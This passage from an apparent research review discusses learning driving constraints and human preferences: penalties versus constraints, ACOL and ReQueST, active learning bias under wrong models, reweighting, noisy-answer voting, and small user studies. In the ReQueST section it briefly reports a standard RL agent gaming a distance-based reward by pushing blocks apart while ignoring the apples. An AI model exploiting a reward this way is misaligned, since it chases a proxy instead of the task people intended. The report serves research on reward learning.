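The car has to hold a target speed in the first scenario, pull over in the second, and hold its speed again in the third, where three vehicles block the road. The rules about discomfort are the same throughout. The two ways of using them are

$$\text{penalty:}\ \max_x\ \theta^\top x-\kappa\,\phi^\top x \qquad\quad \text{constraint:}\ \max_x\ \theta^\top x\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \phi^\top x\le 1$$

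where θᵀx and φᵀx are again reward and discomfort, and κ is the penalty weight, the amount of reward that one unit of discomfort cancels.

Some invented numbers show why one value of κ can fail. Suppose the maker tuned κ to 3 in the first scenario.

| Scenario | Drive | Reward | Discomfort | Reward minus penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Squeeze past the other car | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 | No |
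| Hold speed | Change lanes early | 9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Hold speed | Stay behind | 4 | 0.1 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Pull over | Stay in lane | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Pull over | Cross to the right | 2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Blocked road | Drive between the vehicles | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | No |
| Blocked road | Stop | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Yes |

In the first scenario, the penalty and the constraint both lead to the early lane change, as would any penalty weight between 1.4 and 7.1. When the car has to pull over, crossing to the right gains 2 units of reward but adds 0.8 units of discomfort, for a penalty of 2.4. The penalty is too strong, so the car stays in its lane and fails the task. At the roadblock, the same penalty is too weak to keep the car from driving between the vehicles. Doing so gains 8 units of reward over stopping, and the penalty for the extra discomfort is only 5.4.

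Pulling over requires a weight below 2.5 and the roadblock requires one above 4.4, so no single weight works for both. With the constraint, the planner selects the right drive every time because it compares rewards only among the drives within the limit.

The right penalty weight depends on the units of the reward and on how much reward the car can gain by breaking the rules, which changes with the task and the traffic. Measuring travel time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the reward by 60. This leaves the constrained choice unchanged, but with a penalty it has the same effect as dividing the weight by 60.

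The simulation showed the same pattern. Lindner and colleagues planned the best drive for penalty weights from 0 to about 2, and each scenario needed a different weight to find the best drive with discomfort below 1. In all three scenarios, even the drive planned with the smallest weight that met this limit earned less reward than the drive planned with the limit as a constraint.

This shortfall may occur because no penalty weight can select the drive that the constraint selects. For example, suppose three drives have rewards of 10, 8 and 7.5 and discomforts of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and the constraint selects the second. The first drive scores highest when the penalty weight is below about 1.9, and the third scores highest above that. Testing only a few weights could also cause the shortfall.

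### What a guarantee costs in driving

With intervals that guarantee a correct result, ACOL needed about 100,000 yes/no answers to find the best controller in the first scenario, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. With intervals that Lindner and colleagues narrowed by hand, it needed only about 1,000. They tested many widths, and above a certain width ACOL returned the right controller in every test, although there is no proof that it always will with these intervals. Results were similar in the other two scenarios.

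Whether a maker could afford either number of answers depends on what each answer requires. The prices below use the $1.30 per answer that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for language-model data. That figure would be far too low for a test ride.

| | 1,000 answers | 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute rides | 83 hours | 8,333 hours |
| Ten-second clips | 2.8 hours | 278 hours |
| Labour at $1.30 per answer | $1,300 | $130,000 |

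A thousand rides are feasible, since 20 passengers could each do their share in about four hours. A hundred thousand rides would take one person more than four years of full-time work and would cover only one list of controllers in one scenario. A large company could pay for that many short clips, but a clip can't convey how hard a car brakes.

The guarantee also covers only wrong choices caused by unlucky answers, limiting that risk to 5 percent. It doesn't protect against overly polite passengers, who would mislead the learner as surely with 100,000 answers as with 1,000. For most makers, the hand-tuned version therefore seems the better starting point.

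Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the width. Lindner and colleagues could tell which widths were safe because they knew the right controller. A carmaker with real passengers doesn't know the right controller, so it would have to choose the width in simulation and hope that the passengers' answers are no noisier than the simulated ones.

A partial remedy is to use some of the saved answers for a separate check, in which the maker asks new passengers only about the controller the learner chose. Because the maker fixes the number of questions in advance, an ordinary confidence interval is valid. If 60 percent of passengers accept the controller, about 100 answers are enough to distinguish that rate from 50 percent. The check can reveal that the chosen controller is unacceptable, but not that the learner wrongly rejected a faster one.

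The counts also depend heavily on the answering formula. If passengers rejected the drive at 0.2 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.6, the number of answers needed would fall from 100 to about five. Real passengers may well be that consistent about clearly bad drives, but they will disagree with one another about where the limit lies, which the formula leaves out.

### How far the constraint's advantage extends

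The comparison of penalties and constraints used the true weights and the true limit rather than ones learned from answers, so it supports a narrower claim than "constraints are more robust". Lindner and colleagues measured the number of queries separately, running the learner from scratch in each scenario.

ACOL saves questions by ignoring whatever cannot affect the current choice. If no promising controller in the first scenario drives backwards, asking how much passengers mind reversing is of little use. Reversing may be an obvious option at the roadblock, but the estimate of its weight could be poor. A constraint transfers well if it is accurate everywhere, but a learner that asks only a few targeted questions makes it accurate only where the first task required.

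The simulator also defines what people find acceptable with the same weights and the same limit in all three scenarios, which partly explains why the constraint carries over. Real passengers might tolerate a smaller gap while pulling over in an emergency than on an open road. The maker would then have to ask about the limit again, much as it would have to retune a penalty.

A maker that knows the limit can retune a penalty without asking people any more questions, by trying penalty weights in simulation until the drive respects the limit. The constraint's main advantage is therefore that the maker has learned where the limit lies. A maker that knows only a penalty has to ask people again whenever the task changes.

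This constraint limits a drive's total discomfort rather than enforcing each rule separately. Lindner and colleagues score a drive by its feature counts, which normally means adding up the features over all the steps. On that reading, a car that breaks the speed limit for three steps has a discomfort of 0.9, which is acceptable, but a fourth step makes the drive unacceptable. Passing through the exact centre of another car for one step adds 1.08, only just over the limit. Less of one kind of rule-breaking can therefore allow more of another, but a higher reward cannot offset any of it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a single additive constraint may not suit every application, and they expect that their theory could extend to several constraints that must all hold.

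The known reward is another strong assumption. The passenger has to judge comfort and safety while ignoring travel time, and if they answer "no" only because a slow drive bored them, the learner will count that as evidence of discomfort. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier constraint-learning methods for requiring this separation, through either a known task reward or separate labels for the task and safety. It instead assumes that each preference reflects an unknown mixture of objectives. This assumption is closer to how passengers judge a ride, but it gives up the simplification that lets ACOL concentrate its questions on the limit.

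A hard limit can also leave no permitted action. Suppose a lorry is approaching fast from behind while the three vehicles block the road ahead, so that every possible drive brings the car too close to something. A penalty would still rank these drives, but the constraint rules them all out, and ACOL would have no controller to return. The planner in the experiment has a fallback, because its version of the cross-entropy method keeps the controllers with the least discomfort until enough of them meet the limit. In an emergency it would therefore choose the least uncomfortable drive. Choosing well would require learned weights that are accurate far beyond the limit, but ACOL stops collecting answers about a controller once it is clearly unacceptable.

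Newer work on constraints often starts from other kinds of data. *DRIVE* (2025) infers driving constraints from recorded traffic and compares several planning methods on two recordings. The methods violated limits on speed and vehicle dynamics at rates of 2.9 to 7.5 percent on one recording and 5.3 to 32.2 percent on the other. A learned constraint thus protects people only as well as the planner enforces it. Yes/no answers about whole drives don't identify the moment that made a drive unacceptable. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses the same problem in its own labels by learning how much each time step contributed to the violation.

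### Asking about drives that never took place

Lindner and colleagues could test dangerous controllers safely because they already had a simulator. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method for cases where none exists. They call it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", and it has three stages:

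1. The learner collects examples of behaviour and trains a neural network to predict what happens after each action. This network serves as a simulator.
2. The learner uses it to invent short sequences of behaviour. The respondent labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of four networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the respondent is satisfied with the predictions.
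3. An agent plans its actions in the real environment, using the learned simulator and the learned reward.

Because the learner constructs its queries, it can ask about situations that no recording contains. It looks for the sequence ξ that maximises

$$J(\xi)+\gamma\,\log p(\xi)$$

where J measures how useful the query would be, p is the probability that the learned simulator gives to the sequence, and γ sets how realistic the query has to be. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J and asked one query for each in turn. The first looks for sequences on which the four networks disagree. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, which reveals bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth looks for sequences unlike any the respondent has labelled.

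Simulated respondents answered all the queries. In a simple navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and near it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines whose queries covered only behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

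Reddy and colleagues designed this task as a sanity check, so the result illustrates the idea more than it tests it. ReQueST could place the agent anywhere on the map, including inside the trap, while the baselines had to move the agent there. When the test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

Car Racing, a top-down video game, was a fairer test because the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. The program labelled driving onto a new stretch of road as good and leaving the road as unsafe. ReQueST's agent drove better than both baselines' agents, mainly because the baselines' queries were repetitive and their cars rarely left the road. Leaving out the queries with the lowest predicted reward harmed ReQueST's performance most, which again suggests that a learner needs examples of bad driving to learn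 what to avoid.

Actively selecting sequences with the four scores also led to clearly better driving than sampling them at random from the same learned simulator, although each result comes from only three runs. The queries had to be realistic, because sequences that were impossible under the learned simulator were hard to interpret and label, even though they scored higher on J.

ReQueST treats danger as a penalty rather than a constraint. In the navigation task, a good step scored 1 and an unsafe one scored −10. In Car Racing, a good step scored 10 and an unsafe one scored −1, because Reddy and colleagues did not want the agent to drive too cautiously. They had to choose by hand how to weigh progress against danger in each task, just as the maker had to choose κ. With the Car Racing values, an agent would leave the road for nine steps to reach one new stretch.

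The first stage can also be dangerous. In these experiments the learner collected most of its examples by acting at random, which might lead a real car into the situations that ReQueST is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or spreading the risk over many later tasks that share one simulator.

### ReQueST with people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced both the random exploration and the simulated respondent with human contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

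Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and their recordings trained the simulator. One contractor then judged 500 invented clips by drawing a curve that showed how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The learner next constructed 200 clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward, and a contractor judged those too. The judging took ten hours and the exploration took 160, so 94 percent of the human time went into the simulator, and choosing better clips could have saved little of the total. Performance levelled off after about 250 clips, and none of the four baselines replaced the chosen clips with random ones.

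The agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard learning algorithm given the true reward collected all three but fell more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, and every fall during its training happened because a contractor made a mistake while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the training without recordings of falls, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had marked positions near the edge as bad, which was enough to keep the agent away from it.

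The standard algorithm's difficulties also illustrate the problem with penalties. The algorithm lost one point for each fall. When Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10 points, it failed to learn the task.

In another version of the arena, the standard algorithm's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. Its agent pushed the blocks apart to get a high reward and mostly ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because its reward came from the contractors' judgements and it had learned to keep away from the blocks.

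For a car maker, the exploration might be the cheapest part, since people already record large amounts of mostly safe driving. But the method needs respondents who can recognise danger, and it needs warning signs for them to see. Rahtz and colleagues describe a case that lacks such signs, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until its grip opens.

Two technical limits matter more for driving. The learned simulator did not stay accurate for a whole episode, so it could not show in advance that the finished agent was safe. Planning was also slow. An episode equivalent to 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes to run, even with 50 machines, which is 60 times too slow to control a moving car. Rahtz and colleagues also wanted to compare their method with one that learns a constraint, but they note that nobody could safely evaluate the resulting agent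 without a simulator.

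## Simulations in which the learner misunderstands the respondent

In most of the simulations so far, the respondent had the kind of reward function that the learner assumed, but real passengers may not. If their discomfort rises with the square of the car's speed and the learner assumes that it rises in proportion to speed, no number of answers will give the learner the right rule. Active selection can make this error larger. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that an active learner uses its model both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions, so a wrong model also leads to a poor set of questions.

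### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that speed runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the car's top speed, and that discomfort equals speed squared. The learner asks passengers to rate drives at different speeds and fits a straight line to their ratings. The car will later use all speeds equally often.

If the learner spreads its questions evenly over the range, it learns the line "speed minus 1/6". This line has an average squared error of 1/180, the lowest possible for a straight line.

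An active learner asks the questions that its model predicts will be most informative. When the model is a straight line, those questions are at the two ends of the range, because two distant points fix a slope better than two close ones. The learner asks half of its questions at speed 0 and half at speed 1, and fits the line "discomfort equals speed". The average squared error is now 1/30, six times as large as before.

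| Speed | True discomfort | Line from evenly spread questions | Line from questions at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

The active learner's line is exactly right at both speeds it queried, so its data show no sign of the error. More answers at these two ends only increase its confidence. If the learner had allowed for a curve, it would also have queried speeds in the middle and found the right rule.

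Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) use a similar illustration in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They fit a curve and a straight line to data from a curve, once with points from the whole range and once with points from only part of it. The model with the right shape can still predict the rest of the curve from the restricted data. The straight line fits the restricted data but is badly wrong elsewhere.

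Tang and colleagues split the error into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best rule that the model allows, and f̂ the rule that the learner ends up with. The average squared error over the cases that matter is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

For the active learner's line, these parts are 1/180, 5/180 and 0. No choice of questions can reduce the 1/180, because it comes from using a straight line. The 5/180 comes entirely from asking only at the ends.

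The last part is zero here, but in nonlinear models it raises the total if the learner's data push its rule further in the direction in which the model is already wrong, and lowers the total if they push the other way. Tang and colleagues built a scoring rule that rewards questions for being informative, for resembling the cases that matter, and for pushing against the model's error. They report that it beat scoring rules that used only one or both of the first two criteria. But the learner doesn't know the truth, so it has to estimate which way its model errs.

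### Active learning bias

Sloman and colleagues use the term active learning bias for error that remains, however many answers the learner collects, because it chose its questions actively. They measure it as

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{expected loss of the actively trained model}}{\text{expected loss of the best model in the class}}-1$$

The loss is averaged over the cases the learner will have to predict. With squared error, the bias in the speed example is 6 − 1 = 5. Random selection from those cases has no such bias in the long run, because the fitted line approaches the best line.

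Sloman and colleagues first ran 1,000 simulated experiments, each with a new quadratic curve and noisy measurements between 0 and 100. One learner fitted a straight line, one a quadratic and one a cubic, and each took 100 measurements, chosen either actively or at random. They scored each learner by the probability it assigned to 100 new measurements.

The quadratic and cubic learners reached the lowest possible error sooner with active selection than with random selection, but the straight-line learner ended with a higher error under active selection. Across the 1,000 curves, the bias was larger when the best straight line fit the curve less well. The same was true when the learner fitted a quadratic to a cubic.

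In these models, the learner's choice of questions does not depend on the answers. It could choose all 100 measurement points before the session began, and they would be the same for a nearly straight curve as for one that bent sharply. The learner therefore will not detect its mistake and change its questions. More complicated models do take the answers into account, but they still interpret them with the same wrong assumptions.

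### Gambles and prospect theory

Sloman and colleagues then tested a problem closer to preference learning. The learner had a pool of 200 gambles, each offering a gain of G with probability p and a loss of L otherwise. In each query, the respondent accepted or declined one gamble.

The learner assumed a simple version of expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. The simulated respondents followed prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people actually decide, in which losses count for more than gains and people distort probabilities. The value of a gamble under each theory is

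$$\text{expected utility:}\ \ pG^{\alpha}-(1-p)L^{\alpha}\qquad\quad\text{prospect theory:}\ \ w(p)\,G^{\alpha}-\Lambda\,w(1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

Here α controls how quickly sensitivity declines as amounts grow, Λ is the extra weight on losses, and w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ) is the distorted probability. If γ is 0.5, for example, a respondent treats a 1 percent chance as if it were 12 percent. The probability that the respondent takes the gamble is a logistic function of its value, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner had to find only α.

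A coin toss that wins $16 or loses $9 has an expected utility of 0.5 when α = 0.5, so the learner predicts that the respondent will take it 62 percent of the time. A respondent with γ = 0.5, Λ = 1.5 and the same α values it at −0.22 and takes it only 45 percent of the time. The learner cannot correct this error by changing α, because a coin toss whose gain is larger than its loss has positive expected utility for any positive α.

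Sloman and colleagues again ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each and measured the error over all 200 gambles. When respondents followed expected utility, active selection learned faster than random selection and both reached nearly the lowest possible error. When respondents followed prospect theory, active selection ended with a higher error than random selection. The bias again tended to increase with the mismatch between the learner's model and the respondent, though less regularly than for the curves.

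This is the clearest case in which a learner would have predicted its respondents better by choosing questions at random. But the learner's model had only one unknown, and the respondents were programs. The experiment shows that a familiar theory of choice can be wrong enough to cause this problem, but not how often it happens with the models designers use.

### Assuming noisier answers

Sloman and colleagues removed the bias in the curve experiments by making the learner assume ten times as much noise as there was. Active selection then ended with almost the same error as random selection. Making the learner overestimate how erratic choices were had the same effect in the gamble experiment. In a further test, where yes/no answers were generated from a curve and the learner fitted a straight line, assuming extra noise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

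A learner that expects more noise chooses slightly different questions and makes vaguer predictions, which are less wrong when the model is wrong. Either effect could explain the lower bias. To separate them, Sloman and colleagues gave the noise-expecting learner the questions that the original learner had chosen. The bias fell by almost the same amount, so nearly all of the benefit came from the vaguer predictions.

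This makes the remedy less impressive, because it can improve the loss without correcting the learner's estimates. The loss measures how much probability the learner gave to what happened. If the learner assumes bell-shaped noise with ten times the spread, the penalty for a miss of any given size is divided by 100. In the speed example, the learner could keep its wrong line, still predict a discomfort of 0.5 where the truth is 0.25, and get a much better score. Its stated confidence would be more accurate, which is useful if that confidence determines when to stop asking questions or leave a decision to a person. But a maker that picks a car from the line alone would pick the same car.

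A learner that assumes twice the noise needs four times as many answers to reach the same stated confidence, and one that assumes ten times the noise needs 100 times as many. If the number of answers is fixed, the intervals are wider instead. Sloman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a maker whose model was nearly right would give up most of the questions saved by active selection to guard against a small error.

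### Moral preferences

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests a wider range of mistaken assumptions. It considers questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, dependants and years on the waiting list. Psychologists have found that people's answers to such questions can shift with experience, that people may not reason by adding up weighted factors, and that they may answer the same question differently on another day.

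Keswani and colleagues compared random selection with two active methods. The first uses a support vector machine to fit a straight boundary between the comparisons that the respondent decided each way. It then asks about the comparison closest to that boundary, which is the one the model places nearest to a tie. The second, which they call Bayesian, uses the information-gain rule of Houlsby and colleagues. At each step, both active methods chose from 1,000 new random comparisons. All three learners then fitted the same kind of linear model to their answers, so any difference in results came from the questions.

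Each test used 50 simulated respondents, who answered between 5 and 50 questions, and measured how many of 1,000 new comparisons the learner predicted correctly. When all the learner's assumptions held, both active methods beat random selection.

In one set of tests, the respondent changed its weights after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some respondents considered every feature at first and later only the one that mattered most to them. Others started with one feature and later considered all of them, and some switched to completely new weights.

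With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random selection within 10 more questions when respondents simplified after 10 answers, and within 20 when they switched to new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods did no better than random selection for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. All the learners were still fitting outdated answers, but the active ones were also using those answers to choose new questions. Active selection stayed ahead throughout when the change was milder, such as when respondents went from using all the features to using only the four most important.

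Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. Discarding the first 20 of 50 answers loses 40 percent of them, and the designer has to know roughly when people's preferences settle.

Other respondents used a small decision tree, a series of if-then rules such as favouring patients over 50 regardless of their exact age, but the learner still fitted a weighted sum. With few features, the active methods did about as well as random selection or worse. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions.

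Active selection did better when the mismatch was smaller. Some respondents used weighted sums with interactions, such as when a patient's number of dependants counts for more if the patient is young. Both active methods could still beat random selection as long as there were far fewer interactions than features. When respondents used information that the learner did not have, the advantage of active selection shrank as the number of missing features grew.

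A wrong model thus mostly removed the benefit of active selection here, whereas in the gamble experiment it made active selection clearly worse. The short sessions may explain this difference. Active learning bias is an error that remains after many answers, and with at most 50 questions and up to 16 features, the learners may still have gained enough from well-chosen questions to offset it.

Keswani and colleagues also distinguished noise in the response from noise in the preference. With response noise, the respondent works out how much better one option is and then makes a random error, so they choose wrongly more often when the options are close. The Bayesian method beat random selection even when this noise was high, and at one high level it was ahead after 20 questions. The method that looks for ties lost its advantage as the noise increased.

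With preference noise, the respondent draws slightly different weights for each question. Both active methods then did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level.

A likely explanation is that, under preference noise, larger differences between the options do not make answers more reliable. Suppose that one drive is better by 1 unit and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the respondent picks the better drive 84 percent of the time. If the learner doubles all the differences between the drives, the gap becomes 2 units. Under response noise, the respondent is then right 98 percent of the time. Under preference noise, the error doubles along with the gap, so the respondent is still right only 84 percent of the time. An information-gain learner that assumes response noise will therefore choose questions with large contrasts and get less reliable answers than it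 predicts.

The reason a passenger's answers vary therefore matters to a car maker. Active selection works well when the passenger cannot quite feel the difference between two drives, but when the passenger cares more about speed on the way to work than on the way home, it works well only if the learner includes time of day among its features.

### Richer models

The most direct remedy is to use a model that can represent more kinds of respondent. In the speed example, adding a term for the square of speed eliminates the error. An unnecessary term seems to do little harm, since the cubic learner in Sloman and colleagues' experiments still learned faster with active selection and had no lasting bias.

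The number of extra answers needed to learn interactions increases with the number of features. A weighted sum of ten features has ten weights, and adding an interaction for every pair makes 55. With an optimal design and equally noisy answers, the larger model needs about 5.5 times as many answers for the same precision. Keswani and colleagues suggest including the interactions but penalising their use, which reduces the number of answers needed if few of the interactions matter.

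Sloman and colleagues also recommend Gaussian processes, but these are harder to interpret than a list of weights. A more flexible model also cannot compensate for a feature that the learner never observes.

### Random questions and reweighting

A learner can also ask some of its questions at random. If a fifth of the questions are random, collecting the same number of actively chosen answers takes 25 percent more questions in total. This increase is small compared with the number of questions active selection can save. In the ten-feature problem, a learner that needed 400 actively chosen answers would need 500 questions, while random selection alone needed about 2,400.

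Random questions alone do not remove much of the bias. In the speed example, spreading a fifth of the questions evenly and leaving the rest at the two ends reduces the error from 6 times the minimum to 4.2 times. Spreading half of them evenly still leaves it at 2.25 times the minimum.

To remove the rest, the learner can give more weight to answers that it was unlikely to ask for. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that do this for a learner that picks M queries from a pool of N without repeating any. The weight of the answer to query number m is

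$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that query at that step. If it picked every query by chance, all the weights are 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the weighted average loss equals the true average loss in expectation, provided that every remaining query always has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring query breaks this condition, but adding a share of random questions restores it.

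However, the weights can make most of the chosen answers nearly worthless. Suppose a learner asks 100 questions from a pool of 1,000, choosing the highest-scoring question 80 percent of the time and a random one 20 percent of the time. Each random answer then has a weight between 4.6 and 5, and each chosen answer has a weight of at most 0.1. The 20 random answers carry about 96 percent of the total weight. By a standard rule of thumb, all 100 answers are worth about as much as 22 equally weighted ones, so the maker loses most of the benefit of choosing the questions.

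A softer rule, which picks each query with a probability that rises with its score, reduces this problem because no answer gets an extreme weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the probability is proportional to the model's loss on each query, any number of answers gives the pool's average loss exactly. No learner can achieve this, because its loss on a query can't be computed until the query is answered, but good scores approximate these probabilities better than poor ones.

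Whether the weights improve the final model depends on the kind of model. In a linear regression, they brought the fitted line close to the best possible one with only a few points. In neural networks that classified images, they slightly reduced accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the reduction to two errors that partly cancel. A large network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look smaller than it is, while active selection collects unusually hard examples, which makes the error look larger. The weights remove only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first. By this reasoning, reweighting should help a learner with a handful of driving features more than one that trains a large reward model, though neither experiment involved preferences.

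A less demanding use of the random answers is to test the model. In the speed example, a few ratings at middling speeds would show that the line is too high there, which the answers at the ends could not show. Testing takes more answers when they are yes/no. A maker would need about 70 answers to gambles of the same kind to distinguish the 45 percent of coin tosses that the respondent accepts from the 62 percent that the learner predicts. It probably makes sense to start with a modest share of random questions as a check, and to use reweighting or a richer model only if the check fails.

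### Voting against false answers

The remedies so far deal with a model that has the wrong form. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with respondents who sometimes give the opposite of their true preference. Its learner starts with all the reward functions that a neural network can represent and removes those that disagree with the answers. If it required perfect agreement, one false answer would permanently remove the true reward function.

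To prevent this, the learner collects answers in batches of ten and counts how many agree with each reward function. If the designer allows for 20 percent false answers, a reward function stays in the set as long as at least eight of the ten answers agree with it. The learner does not need to identify the false answers. Xie and colleagues proved that this rule always keeps the true reward function in the set, provided that no batch contains more than two false answers.

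The voting method selected a pair of clips only if at least 5 of 16 sampled networks favoured each clip. A program gave the answers and reversed a random selection of them in each batch. The comparison method used a similar disagreement rule but fitted its networks with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each score below is an average over five runs, with the comparison method first and the voting method second.

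| Task | Score with the true reward | No false answers | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 / 138 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 / 459 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 / 135 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

The two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks when all answers were true. With 30 percent false answers, the voting method kept most of its performance, while the comparison method lost more than two thirds of its score on the pole task.

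Tolerating false answers makes each batch less informative. A reward function that agrees with each answer only by chance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a batch if it must match all ten answers, but about a 1 in 18 chance if eight matches are enough. Xie and colleagues allowed 33 to 60 percent more questions when 20 percent of the answers were false. The question budget rose from 500 to 800 for the pole, from 800 to 1,200 for walking, from 1,000 to 1,500 for the humanoid, and from 300 to 400 for turning objects in a robot hand. Xie and colleagues chose these budgets, so smaller ones might also have worked.

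The main experiments also set the tolerance to the actual rate of false answers, which a developer would not know. A separate test on the walking task suggests that overestimating this rate is safer than underestimating it. When 20 percent of answers were false, a tolerance of 30 percent made little difference, but a tolerance of zero caused a large drop in performance.

The proof requires a limit on false answers in every batch, not just on average. If each answer is independently false with probability 0.2, about a third of batches will contain three or more false answers, and any one of these batches can remove the true reward function. A designer who expects 20 percent of answers to be false should therefore allow for considerably more, which makes each batch even less informative.

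The voting rule also depends on the false answers being scattered. The respondent who takes only 45 percent of the $16-or-$9 coin tosses contradicts every version of expected utility in 55 percent of answers. If a learner considered only expected utility and asked ten questions like this one, it would usually get five or six answers that fit none of its candidates. No candidate would then get eight votes, so the maker could at least tell that the model is wrong.

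## Studies with people in driving and robotics

Simulations can't show whether people find a learner's questions answerable, or whether they like the behaviour that results from their answers. Researchers in driving and robotics have tested both with people, but the studies are small, and most participants watched simulated cars on a screen.

### The early driving studies

Sadigh and colleagues followed their 2017 simulations of volume removal with a user study on driving. Bıyık and Sadigh report that the participants had similar preferences, and the pair found the same in their own study a year later. This similarity makes it hard to tell whether the learner adapted to individual people. If nearly everyone wants the same driving, sensible default settings would satisfy them without any questions.

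Bıyık and Sadigh recruited ten people aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulators before. Each person answered 150 pairwise comparisons about driving and 150 about a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. The learner chose the queries in batches of ten, using volume removal and successive elimination. Participants were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and in the tossing task they could pick either basket as the target.

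Eight of the ten participants had similar driving preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The estimates of these two people's weights remained less certain even after 150 answers. The tossing task shows more clearly that the method can distinguish between people's preferences, since three participants preferred the closer basket and the learned weights reflected this.

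Bıyık and Sadigh report that 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 for reasonable tossing. They judged this from the behaviour the learner planned after different numbers of answers, and Bıyık and colleagues later described the convergence as qualitative. The car's speed was fixed, so the planner controlled only the steering. Nobody answered randomly selected questions for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many questions active selection saved.

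Choosing queries in batches kept the waiting short. With the 2018 software, choosing 70 driving queries took about six minutes in batches, compared with an hour and a half one at a time. People in an earlier study of one-at-a-time selection had raised concerns about its speed.

### Easier questions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice a difference between questions chosen with volume removal and questions chosen with information gain. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve watched a real one-armed Fetch robot reach for a target among obstacles. In each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen with each rule, and did not know which rule was used for each question.

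After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, including the one with the real robot. Volume removal produced several questions whose options they couldn't tell apart. Information gain did so significantly less often in driving and tossing.

At the end of these two tasks, participants also compared two behaviours, one for each rule, planned from the 15 answers to that rule's questions. They significantly preferred the behaviour based on information gain. Bıyık and colleagues left out this test for the Fetch robot because planning its movements would have taken too long, so the real-robot results cover only how easy the questions were.

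According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), information gain favours pairs that tie under the learner's current estimate of the weights but differ widely in their features. Suppose the learner estimates a weight of 1 on both space and speed, but the passenger's true weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The learner would predict a tie between two drives if one had one more unit of space and one less unit of speed than the other, and also if both differences were three units. The passenger would choose the drive with more space 73 percent of the time in the first comparison and 95 percent in the second.

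The study compared information gain only with volume removal, which may have been a weak baseline. Volume removal scores near-identical drives highly, and the learner could find many of them in its fixed pool of 500,000 queries. In the accompanying driving simulations, respondents averaged 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal, but information gain was only slightly better than random selection. People might therefore have found randomly selected questions nearly as easy as those chosen by information gain.

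### Asking for the reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They call this a feature query. The learner assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward, and that they name feature f with probability

$$P(f\mid w,Q)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w_f\,|\Delta\phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,w_i\,|\Delta\phi_i|}}$$

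where Δφ is the difference between the two drives on a feature, and β determines how reliably people name the right one.

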